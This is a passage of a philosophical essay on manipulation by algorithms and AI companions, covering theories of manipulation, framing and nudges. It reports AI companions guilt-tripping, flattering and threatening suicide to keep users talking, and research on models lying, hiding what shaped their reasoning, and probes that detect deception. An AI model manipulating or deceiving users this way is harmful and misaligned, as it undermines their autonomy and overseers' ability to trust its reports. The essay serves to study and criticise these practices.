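This is the right way to exclude Brandon, but it still lets in cases that aren't manipulation. A reading app might test many explanations of long division and keep the one that helps most children understand it. The app shows that explanation because of its effect on the children, yet it isn't manipulating them. Pepp and her colleagues offer only a necessary condition, so something else has to distinguish the two apps. A trickery theorist would naturally say that the other app selects for an effect that depends on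 a false belief or unfitting guilt, while the reading app selects for understanding.

Graff objects that the outputs of a complex learning system are often impossible to explain, and that a company shouldn't escape criticism for that reason. This matters less than it seems to, because even if nobody can say why a network chose a particular photograph for Alice, the company knows that it trained the network to increase clicks and viewing time. That explanation is usually enough to meet Pepp's condition, though it may not show which weakness in Alice the network relied on.

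### Looking for someone who intended it

Those who think manipulation requires an intention can say that the app's users suffered something bad other than manipulation, or that the manipulator is a person using a tool. Graff examines three places where the intention might be and finds problems with each.

Intentions are hard to attribute to companies. Philosophers who write about group intentions mostly reduce them to the intentions of individuals. We might instead attribute an intention to a company whenever that best explains its behaviour, but companies control their public statements carefully, so the evidence is poor. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice that app makers who want to maximize revenue should consider several ways of making money. Graff points out that wanting revenue doesn't show an intention to manipulate anyone to get it.

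The second place to look for an intention is the mind of some employee, but in a large company each person may foresee only part of the result. The engineer in the example may never have read the winning message. The third place is the algorithm itself, but Graff thinks that critics of social media shouldn't rest their case on the controversial idea that an algorithm can have intentions.

The second possibility deserves more credit than Graff gives it. Sooner or later, somebody reads the records. Once a manager has seen why people stay and leaves the program running, she is knowingly using a false message to keep them there. That is manipulative even if she didn't write the message and formed the intention only after the program was running. The difficult cases are those where nobody reads the records, or where the system produces a different message for every user and there is no list to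 read.

The encyclopedia mentions a compromise view, that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and counts Pepp and her colleagues among its supporters. In Nyholm's version, machines can relate to people in "manipulation-like" ways, just as a robot can have the facial expressions of an emotion without the feeling. They can also belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people, since humans design, monitor and update the machines and decide whether to keep using them.

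The first part is hard to deny, but we still need an account of manipulation to identify which machine influences are manipulation-like. The second part works well for the manager who has read the records. But if nobody on the team intended or noticed the result, it is unclear how the team manipulates when none of its members does.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) asks what it takes to be manipulated, rather than what it takes to manipulate. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Klenk argues that Othello would have the same complaint if Iago were a cyborg. If Othello had suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, his jealousy would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. So a machine without intentions can leave people manipulated, provided it contributes to an injustice.

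Separating the two questions helps, and it fits the earlier suggestion that a sincere salesman might leave Ruth manipulated without acting manipulatively. The appeal to injustice is less convincing. An injustice also explains why a robbery victim hands over her purse, so much depends on the words "in the relevant way". It would be simpler to say that the app's users are manipulated because the program keeps them using it through a false belief and unfitting guilt.

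### Blaming the designer, or changing the subject

Another answer in the encyclopedia is that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This applies Baron's point about recklessness to engineers. Anyone who rewards a program only for minutes of use, and lets it write its own messages, should expect some of them to be false. On this view, the program can be manipulative even if the engineer didn't foresee the message about friends.

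This is a sensible account of who is to blame, but a poor test of whether the users were manipulated. Suppose a second engineer checks thoroughly for false messages and one still gets through. Her users are in the same position as the first engineer's, but if manipulation depends on the designer's carelessness, only the first group can complain of it. Conversely, a careless engineer may be lucky, and her program may end up sending the truthful message about new posts, which would then count as manipulative. Classifying the influence by its effects and the engineer by her care avoids both results.

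Graff would rather stop asking whether such cases are manipulation. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence that predictably risks undermining people's autonomy is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs that wrong. He compares this with exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not anyone wants them to get cancer, and whether or not a particular person gets it.

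Graff uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, running one's own life. It requires that people can act for good reasons and that their choices fit their wider commitments often enough. If Alice has decided to learn French, an evening at a concert does no harm, but a feed that repeatedly diverts her from her plans makes her life less her own. Nys and Engelen object that people's surroundings often push them into irrational choices anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that algorithms which target individual weaknesses add to the ordinary risk.

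The second condition identifies a harm that trickery accounts can miss, because Alice might have a good reason to go to each concert. But the view covers much more than manipulation. A council that allows drilling outside a school during exams predictably and avoidably makes it harder for the pupils to think, which is wrong but not manipulative. Graff doesn't claim otherwise, since he is neutral about whether to call even social media manipulative. His view works better as an addition to a theory of manipulation than as a replacement for one. Two of the dangers he lists, presenting bad reasons as good ones and tempting people to act against their plans, are also close to the faults Noggle's theory describes, except that Graff's view doesn't require a trickster.

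### Could a language model have a view of its own?

Noggle defined ideal beliefs and emotions by the influencer's own view, so he could avoid saying much about which ones are ideal. Graff points out that if the ideal-deviation account removes the trickster, it can no longer rely on that view, and somebody else has to supply the standard.

The program with the table of minutes has no view of what is true, so it can never count as manipulative under an influencer-relative standard. A language model is a less obvious case. It may write the message about friends and yet, when asked separately, correctly answer that a user's friends don't get a notice when she closes the app.

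Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked models questions in neutral settings to find out what they treated as true. Then they gave them a reason to assert something else, and counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the neutral one. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. This is nearly an influencer-relative test for machines, since a model that is sincerely wrong passes it.

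The answer a model gives in a neutral setting might not reflect a view that guides its other answers. Evidence from inside the model could help. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a Llama model. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, it caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive responses in their tests. But a classifier can succeed by detecting that a situation involves deception, without identifying the model's view of the particular fact. To show that the model is trying to mislead someone, researchers would also need to show that this view affects what it writes, for example by altering the internal representation of the view and checking whether the message changes.

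Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be evidence of intent. If a model wrote that the friends won't notice but that the user will stay if she thinks they will, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to mislead her. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because models can leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the hints changed the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

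A model could also resemble the third salesman, with information about what is true that makes no difference to what it asserts. Liang, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Machine Bullshit*. They compared the probability a model assigned to a statement with whether it asserted the statement, and defined an index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability and the assertion. The index is close to 0 both for an honest model, which asserts what it assigns a high probability (r close to 1), and for a consistent liar, which asserts the opposite (r close to −1). If the assertions have nothing to do with the probabilities, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index therefore separates Iago from the careless salesman, which Klenk's definition does not. Training on human approval raised the index, which suggests that some common training methods make models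 more like the careless salesman.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a meal. To apply Noggle's standard, we would need to know how ashamed the assistant thinks he should be. We could ask it, but a model may give one answer to a worried dieter and another to a doctor. We also couldn't check a probe's results, because there is no fact about the right amount of shame to compare them with. If the assistant's answers don't show a fairly stable view, we have to ask how ashamed the user ought to be, or what the developers thought about it, if they thought about it at all.

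## Which emotional appeals by AI systems count as manipulation?

The app that warned users about their friends was imaginary, but real companies sell AI companions that send similar messages. An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Many of these companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so they gain when people keep talking.

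### What companions say when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. A language model, standing in for a real customer, chatted with each app for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

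In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies were classed as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, sent no such replies, so companion apps don't have to send them.

In logs from three chatbots, only 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a goodbye. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so replies to a goodbye are most likely to reach people who have been talking for a while.

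De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five manipulative replies from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results.

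| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
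| Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic. A further 3 per cent ignored the goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues report that the replies raised the number of messages by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, because most people left at once after a neutral farewell. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half.

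Participants also reported how they had felt. Curiosity partly explained why people stayed when Jessie hinted at one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, apparently because people stayed to tell Jessie off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In 250 of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two-fifths answered politely. Some later complained on Reddit that Jessie was clingy or possessive.

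So replies that seemed designed to cause guilt didn't work through guilt. This is compatible with Noggle's definition, which concerns what the influencer attempts. The result may also reflect how briefly people had talked to the chatbot, since few people feel they owe much to a chatbot after fifteen minutes.

A more serious limitation is that a pop-up had told participants to say goodbye. They may have had no other reason to leave, so we can't tell how many stayed against their own judgment, which the Mistake Account requires for pressure to count as manipulative.

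The figure of 37.4 per cent also depends on De Freitas and colleagues' definition of "emotional manipulation" as emotionally charged messages that appear just as a user signals that he is leaving. This includes the most common reply, a protest that he is leaving too soon, which guests often hear from sincere hosts. As a further test, the researchers suggest that if people had stayed because they enjoyed it, the extra time might have been a benefit to them and not a sign of manipulation. But enjoyment may not rule out manipulation, since Wilson, the recovering alcoholic, may well have enjoyed the drinks that Adams pressed on him.

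### Flattery and dependence

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved it. Another companion, which somebody had modelled on a book character with a mental illness, threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up.

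Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because the designs exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, which benefits the product at the user's expense. Their sample is too small to show how common the patterns are, and they recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted about their experiences.

Some of the companions also flattered their users. One woman said she gave up easily when things got hard, and her companion called this a smart way of protecting herself. She came to trust its judgment more and ask for it more often. Another woman could count on her companion to say that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

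Flattery fits the trickery account well. The companion has heard only one side of the quarrel, so it has no good grounds for judging who was right, and the user may come away with a false belief about herself or her boyfriend. The companion doesn't pressure the user, and the flattery isn't necessarily hidden, since the second woman knew that her companion would agree with her and went to it for that reason.

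Dependence is harder to classify. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who increasingly turned to AI companions for support, and who felt sad or heartbroken when the companion's behaviour changed. Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, review a study in which people talked to an AI about personal matters for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3 per cent, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent.

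*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and unhappy people may withdraw from others for reasons unrelated to chatbots. On the other side, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

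A user's dependence on a chatbot doesn't show that anyone has manipulated her. Shi and Fang argue that dependence often begins by accident, when someone using a chatbot for an ordinary task finds it comforting and changes her mind about what AI can offer. If the comfort was real, she has learned something from experience, as a rational person should. On a trickery account, this would be manipulation only if there were a fault in what she came to believe or feel.

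### Four messages for Helen

Helen, who uses a companion app, says goodnight at eleven because she has work in the morning. To avoid the question of whether software can have intentions, suppose that a developer writes the app's messages and knows why they work. He could send her any of these:

- The suffering message tells Helen that the companion will suffer all night if she goes. The developer is sure that it feels nothing.
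- The teaser tells her that there is a message she hasn't seen. There isn't one, but the companion will make something up if she asks.
- The reminder concerns a breathing exercise. Helen is anxious, and earlier she asked the app to make sure she finished it. She is halfway through.
- The famine appeal describes the victims of a famine vividly and accurately, and asks for a donation that would help them.

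The table gives the verdict of each account.

| Message | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Ideal deviation | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering message | Manipulative only if Helen can't easily see what it is for | Manipulative: it works through guilt | Manipulative: false belief and unfitting guilt | Manipulative: it makes leaving unpleasant |
| Teaser | Manipulative only if she can't easily see through it | Manipulative: it works through curiosity | Manipulative: there is nothing to be curious about | Probably not: it offers a reward |
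| Reminder | Not manipulative: she asked for it | Not manipulative, unless a soothing tone does the work | Not manipulative: it is true and relevant | Not manipulative, unless it keeps coming |
| Famine appeal | Not manipulative: its aim is obvious | Manipulative: the vividness does the work | Not manipulative: her sadness would fit the facts | Unclear: refusing may feel bad |

The hidden-influence account can't easily count the suffering message as manipulation, because the companion makes its request to Helen openly. Susser and colleagues could say that the developer's plan is hidden. Helen may take the message for an outburst of feeling and not realize that someone chose the words to keep customers online. But that reply implies that a user who has read about these tactics isn't manipulated by the same message, even if she finds it just as hard to leave.

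The non-rational account classifies the suffering message and the teaser as manipulative, which is the natural verdict, but it also classifies the famine appeal as manipulative, as it did the photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets.

The pressure account explains the suffering message but not the teaser. If missing out counted as a penalty for leaving, every offer would penalize the people who refuse it. The Mistake Account does better because it covers both trickery and pressure. It can also explain a case where Helen doesn't believe anything the companion says, but stays up against her better judgment because she hates to end a conversation badly. She wouldn't be unusual, since more than half of the people who kept writing after Jessie begged them not to leave did so politely.

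The ideal-deviation account seems to me to give the right verdicts on all four messages, but these verdicts depend on facts that Helen can't see on the screen. If her sister has sent an urgent message from a hospital, the teaser draws her attention to something that deserves it. De Freitas and colleagues recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so we can't tell from their audit how many of the companions' hints led to anything. People in their later experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app.

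On Klenk's negligence account, the reminder could become manipulative if the developer sends it only because it will keep Helen on the app for three more minutes. The developer then doesn't care whether it shows her a reason to stay. On Noggle's account it still isn't manipulative, because the developer is drawing her attention to something true and relevant. But if Helen answers that she feels better now, and the reminder reappears every ten seconds, the developer is no longer helping her do what she thinks best.

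The famine appeal would become manipulative if the companion also claimed to have been crying about the victims all day. Like the aunt who invented a cousin's death, the developer would be using a false belief to produce a fitting emotion.

### Is there anything to feel guilty about?

Some people feel guilt towards chatbots. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire on attachment to AI that covers guilt about neglecting it and the wish to comfort its negative emotions. The developer thinks this guilt is unfitting because the companion feels nothing, but not everyone would agree.

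In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that AI systems should be designed so that people's emotional reactions to them reflect the systems' real capacities and moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car presumably doesn't. People "overshoot" when they respond to a machine as though it mattered more than it does, and "undershoot" when they respond as though it mattered less. Their proposal is close to Noggle's ideal of fitting emotion, applied to designers.

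*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes we can assess a system's moral status with reasonable confidence. That is difficult because experts disagree about which machines could have feelings, and about whether a being needs feelings to have moral status.

This is a bigger problem for an objective standard than for Noggle's, which depends only on what the developer thinks. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the companion suffers. He is still manipulating Helen, because he wants her to feel as though its suffering were certain. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that language models could express uncertainty about their moral status and explain the reasons for it. A companion that did this late at night would probably keep its users awake for less time.

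By this standard, a developer who sincerely believed that the companion suffers would not be manipulating Helen, just as the sincere racist wasn't manipulating his audience. But if he believed that the software he built was in pain whenever a customer went to bed, we would expect him to try to change it rather than keep the customer awake. If he doesn't try, we have good reason to doubt his sincerity.

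The companion's claim is also more specific than the claim that AI systems might have feelings. A typical chatbot does no computing for a conversation between messages, so it is hard to see what would be suffering while Helen sleeps. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants drew a different conclusion from a similar thought. She supposed that a companion's sense of time depends almost entirely on its conversations with its user, and that it might therefore need company more than she did.

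If the companion really would be miserable, sympathy might be fitting, but guilt might not be, because guilt is appropriate when someone has done wrong, and going to bed at eleven is not wrong. A human friend who told Helen that he would lie awake in misery unless she stayed on the phone might be telling the truth and still be guilt-tripping her.

So the verdict on the suffering message is more secure than it first appears. It becomes doubtful where real suffering would give the user a strong reason to stay. A person's suicide threat, for example, is an excellent reason not to hang up. The woman whose companion made this threat was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a real person, but whether she had any such reason to stay depends on what the companion is.

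Role-play also makes emotional appeals harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drama as a case where playing on the emotions may not be wrong at all. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, doesn't penalise an assistant for claiming to have emotions if the user asked for role-play. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think it can be healthy for users to mourn an AI companion as they would a character in a film, as long as their ordinary attitudes return when the fiction ends.

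If Helen has chosen a clingy character, she may enjoy its protests during the story. But when she says goodnight because she has work in the morning, she is leaving the story. The message about the character's suffering then uses an emotion that fits the fiction to influence her real decision to go to sleep.

On the ideal-deviation account, a message can also be manipulative without making an emotional appeal. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company whose digital assistants are sentient and want time to rest. The company designs them to express satisfaction about working 168 hours a week, because this makes them more productive. As a result, users who should feel concern for the assistants feel none. If the company knows this, it is manipulating the users.

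### How sad or attached should people be?

People agree that famine victims suffer, but they disagree about how sad Helen should be and how much weight she should give to the victims compared with her own family. One developer may think that a distant child should matter to her as much as her niece does, while his colleague thinks that would be monstrous. If both send her the same appeal, hoping to make her care equally about the two children, only the colleague acts manipulatively by Noggle's standard.

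This verdict does little to help Helen decide whether to trust the appeal. Rather than two strangers' beliefs about nieces, she needs to know about the famine and what her donation would do.

Attachment is even harder to assess, because we can't judge from its good or bad effects whether it is fitting. Grief, for example, can be harmful and entirely appropriate. If people who spend years with an AI companion end up lonelier, they have a reason to spend less time with it, but it doesn't follow that their affection is a mistake.

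Some cases are fairly clear. Schwitzgebel and Sebo give the example of a parent who feels inclined to spend money that should go to a child's emergency dental care on luxury features for a chatbot. Out of affection, the parent gives the chatbot far too much importance. A fault is also easier to find when the attachment rests on a false statement. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether it would recognize her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded it probably did love her.

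Many people, though, are fond of a chatbot without neglecting their children or believing that it loves them. Under an influencer-relative account, whether a developer manipulates these people by encouraging their fondness depends on whether he thinks it is appropriate. He has a financial incentive to think so if his salary depends on their fondness, which makes that belief easy to form.

### Facebook's experiment

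Facebook influenced people's emotional expression in 2012 without sending them any message. For a week in January, the company changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). It left out a proportion of friends' posts that contained positive words for some users, and negative words for others. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The missing posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the News Feed at another time.

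Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, with positive words falling by about one word in a thousand. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so this was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure feelings, because someone whose friends all seem gloomy may tone down a cheerful post out of tact.

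The experiment was well hidden, because users had no easy way of finding out that Facebook was leaving out posts based on their emotional content. It therefore comes close to being manipulation on the hidden-influence account. But Susser and colleagues also require the influencer to exploit a weak point in how people decide, and it isn't obvious that responding to friends' moods is a weakness, or that Facebook was trying to influence a decision. On the non-rational account, the answer depends on whether users picked up their friends' moods automatically or were responding to their friends' news. Facebook clearly didn't pressure users.

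On the ideal-deviation account, we have to ask whether anyone's emotions became unfitting. Suppose a woman's feed leaves out a friend's engagement, which makes her slightly less cheerful that day. She lacks a relevant fact, as did the donors who didn't know about the charity's overheads. But the News Feed always left out much of what people's friends posted, so her usual mood wasn't based on all the relevant facts either, and we have no reason to think it was ideal.

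The researchers also don't seem to have had a view about how cheerful she should be. They wanted to know whether emotions spread. So by Noggle's standard, they weren't acting manipulatively. They might still have been reckless, because they couldn't be sure beforehand that the effects would be so small.

Some people will find this verdict too lenient. According to Sunstein, the experiment alarmed many people because they saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings. The ideal-deviation account can explain that fear. Suppose a platform hides friendly messages from a lonely teenager so that he will feel unwanted and keep scrolling. It would be giving him a false impression of his friends and making him feel a sadness that the people running the platform know is unwarranted.

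Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the experiment, raised a different concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, writing that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The researchers had relied on users' agreement to Facebook's data policy. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but people can still object that it experimented on them without asking. They would have the same complaint about a doctor who secretly gave them a harmless pill to see what it did.

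## Is it manipulative to exploit a person's cognitive biases?

Facebook influenced its users by leaving out some of their friends' posts, but a surgeon can influence a patient just by choosing between two ways of giving the same information. He can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, or that 10 per cent die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation after hearing the survival rate. This is a framing effect, like the one a doctor used to get a depressed patient to choose her treatment.

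Defaults and salience can also change people's choices. A default is what people get if they do nothing. An employer may enrol all its staff in a savings plan and let them opt out, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* mentions rules that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they have said otherwise. Salience is how much something stands out, as a salad might when placed at eye level in a cafeteria. Many nudges use defaults or salience and rely on cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies to judge or choose in ways that the facts don't justify.

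### The best case for hidden influence

Cognitive biases give the hidden-influence account its strongest examples. Psychologists link many biases to mental processes that are fast, automatic and hidden from consciousness. The patient hears every word the surgeon says, but she can't easily tell how his wording affects her, because she would have to know how she would have felt if he had used the other sentence. An employee who stays in the savings plan may never realize there was a decision to make.

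The surgeon's sentence therefore seems to meet all the conditions Susser and colleagues set. He chooses it for its effect, it exploits a weak point in how people decide, and the patient doesn't notice the effect and couldn't easily discover it. A fault is harder to find on a trickery account, because what he tells her is true and relevant.

Political consultants use framing too. Noggle describes how Frank Luntz, who used focus groups to write messages for the Republican Party, recommended calling the American estate tax a "death tax". The political scientist William Gorton considers such tactics potentially manipulative because they change people's attitudes without their knowing how or why. Till Grüne-Yanoff similarly objected that governments that nudge deliberately get around people's reasoning by using biases they know people have.

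The problem with the hidden-influence account is that it treats good and bad uses of a frame alike. One surgeon tells a panicking patient that 90 per cent survive, to calm him. Another says it to sell an unnecessary operation. A third tells an overly casual patient that 10 per cent die, to make him take the surgery seriously. Each chooses his words for an effect the patient won't notice. If that is enough for manipulation, a surgeon can avoid manipulating his patients only by not thinking about how his words will affect them, which would be a strange requirement.

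### Salience out of proportion

Noggle's paper *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) applies his account to nudges in healthcare and public policy. On a pressure account, salience nudges don't appear to be manipulative. On the trickery account, which he prefers, such a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact more salient than its relevance and importance to the decision warrant. A nudge that merely highlights something true and important isn't manipulative. Here Noggle applies his 1996 ideal for attention to new examples.

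Klenk cites the paper to support the claim that salience nudges are manipulative, but leaves out the condition about proportion. Without that condition, a text message reminding someone to take her heart pills would be manipulative, since it makes a fact stand out to change what she does.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) gives an example of how a true statement can fail the test. Suppose a law makes shops label food that contains genetically modified ingredients. Sunstein thinks opponents could plausibly call the labels manipulative if they make people worry without an objective reason. On Noggle's account, it would also matter whether the law's supporters share the worry.

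Sunstein also discusses officials who warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they do X, when the chance would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks it is reasonable to call this mild manipulation, because the officials choose the relative figure to frighten people who would hardly be bothered by the absolute figures. The trickery account offers a more precise explanation of what is wrong, which is that the warning, though true, invites much more fear than an extra 2 in 100,000 deserves.

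The officials could reply that in a country of 100 million people, a risk of 2 in 100,000 means 2,000 deaths. This gives the government a good reason to care about the risk, and Sunstein accepts that saving lives might justify the warning. But the total gives no individual a reason to be frightened for herself, so the warning is still manipulative.

### One sentence, two patients

Suppose an operation kills 10 per cent of patients. Leila dreads surgery and treats the risk as 25 per cent. Owen assumes that bad things happen to other people and treats the risk as 5 per cent. The surgeon tells them both that 90 per cent of patients survive.

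Either of them could work out the correct risk from that sentence. The estimates in this invented example measure how dangerous the operation seems to them when they decide, which may differ from the number they would give if asked.

| Patient | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 25% | 12% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Owen | 5% | 2% | 5 points | 8 points |

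The sentence cuts both estimates by roughly half, which brings Leila closer to the truth and takes Owen further from it. If the surgeon knows what each of them thinks and foresees the effect, on Noggle's account he acts manipulatively toward Owen but not toward Leila. On the hidden-influence account, the two cases don't differ, because neither Leila nor Owen notices the effect.

Surgeons don't usually know their patients' estimates, though. Suppose this one knows only that his sentence halves whatever estimate a patient starts with. It will then improve estimates above about 13.3 per cent. The threshold is there because half of 13.3 is about 6.7, which is as far below 10 as 13.3 is above it. The sentence will make all lower estimates less accurate, including those that were exactly right.

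He might say it to everyone because it helps on average. Leila and Owen's average error fell from 10 points to 5 after he spoke. That would be a reasonable defence of a leaflet, which has to say the same thing to every reader, but it is a poor one in a consulting room, where he could ask Owen how risky he thinks the operation is. If he doesn't bother to ask, he is being reckless in the way Marcia Baron described, even though he isn't trying to mislead Owen.

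The example works neatly because the operation has a known death rate, but no figure can determine whether a 10 per cent risk is worth taking. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that we need some standard of correctness before we can call a choice flawed. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own "purified" preferences as the standard, roughly what she would want without the mistakes. Hausman replies that, according to behavioural economics, people have no stable ranking of their options on which to base this standard.

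Suppose Leila's estimate would be exactly 10 per cent whichever sentence she heard, but she would accept the operation after one and refuse it after the other. There may then be no fact about which choice is really hers. The surgeon can pick the sentence that gets him the answer he wants without moving her away from any ideal we can identify. A trickery theorist could say that he makes her decision depend on the wording, which is irrelevant, but the other wording would have done that too. The hidden-influence account handles this case better, because its defenders can object that he settled the matter for her without her noticing.

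### Does a helpful frame replace the patient's judgment?

Even when the sentence corrects Leila's estimate, someone might object that she did nothing to correct it herself, because the surgeon decided how frightened she should be and made her that frightened. Sunstein quotes a version of this worry from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what happens to our self-respect when others manipulate our choices to promote what they see, perhaps rightly, as our best interest. Hausman adds that helpful framing relies on the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes it is supposed to correct. On Massimo Renzo's view, the surgeon may be a manipulator, as the depressed patient's doctor was.

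But the surgeon hasn't replaced much of Leila's judgment. Her estimate of 25 per cent came from dread, not from thinking about the evidence, and she still has to decide whether the operation is worth the risk. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well when someone nudges them. Many of the mental shortcuts that nudges use are good rules for reasoning, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to think about the problem.

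Parmer worries instead that if nudged people still guide themselves, a designer can rely on them to guide themselves toward the designer's own ends. Suppose the surgeon calms Leila's fears because he knows she will then agree to an operation he can charge for. If he doesn't mention that tablets would work equally well, he is hiding a relevant fact, which is manipulation on the trickery account. If he tells her about the tablets too, and thinks the operation is a sensible choice, then on that account he may be greedy but he isn't manipulative. Klenk would probably still call him manipulative, since a surgeon who only wanted the fee would have said whatever worked.

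The objection is partly right, however, because a frame can be free of manipulation and still be a worse way to treat someone than explaining the risk to her. The surgeon could give Leila both figures and talk to her about why the operation scares her. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, which is about decisions not to attempt resuscitation, holds that doctors' selective phrasing should meet the usual standards of disclosure and support patients' capacity to make an informed decision. "90 per cent survive" discloses the risk to both patients, but it impairs Owen's decision.

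### If some frame is unavoidable

The surgeon might say that he had to phrase it somehow. Even if he gave both figures, one would have to come first, and the order might also influence the patient. Sunstein uses this kind of argument to defend defaults. Somebody has to decide what happens when people leave a form blank, so he thinks choosing one default over another isn't manipulative as long as the official isn't hiding or suppressing anything.

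The encyclopedia answers with an example in which Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival off the train.

The story shows that an influence can be wrong even if some influence of the same kind was bound to happen, but it doesn't show that the surgeon is like Jones. Jones could have stood still and bumped people only by accident. A surgeon who knows about framing can't influence his patient only by accident, because he will know the likely effect of whatever he says. He could toss a coin, but that would leave Leila terrified half the time for no reason. Since he has to choose, he needs a standard for choosing well. On the trickery account, he should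 use the words that he thinks will leave the patient with the most accurate view.

The chairman of a flying club arranged a series of votes so that the members would lease the aircraft he preferred. William Riker defended him with an argument like the surgeon's, that no order of votes was neutral and a different order could have produced a different result. Noggle finds the argument less convincing when Riker applies it to gerrymandering, because even if no way of drawing electoral districts is uniquely correct, some ways are less legitimate than others.

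Another common defence of nudges is that they only replace existing influences with others of the same kind. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if this makes typical nudges innocent, it does the same for a neurochemical intervention that seems clearly wrong. Trickery theorists don't need the defence, because they judge an influence by whether it takes a person toward or away from the ideals.

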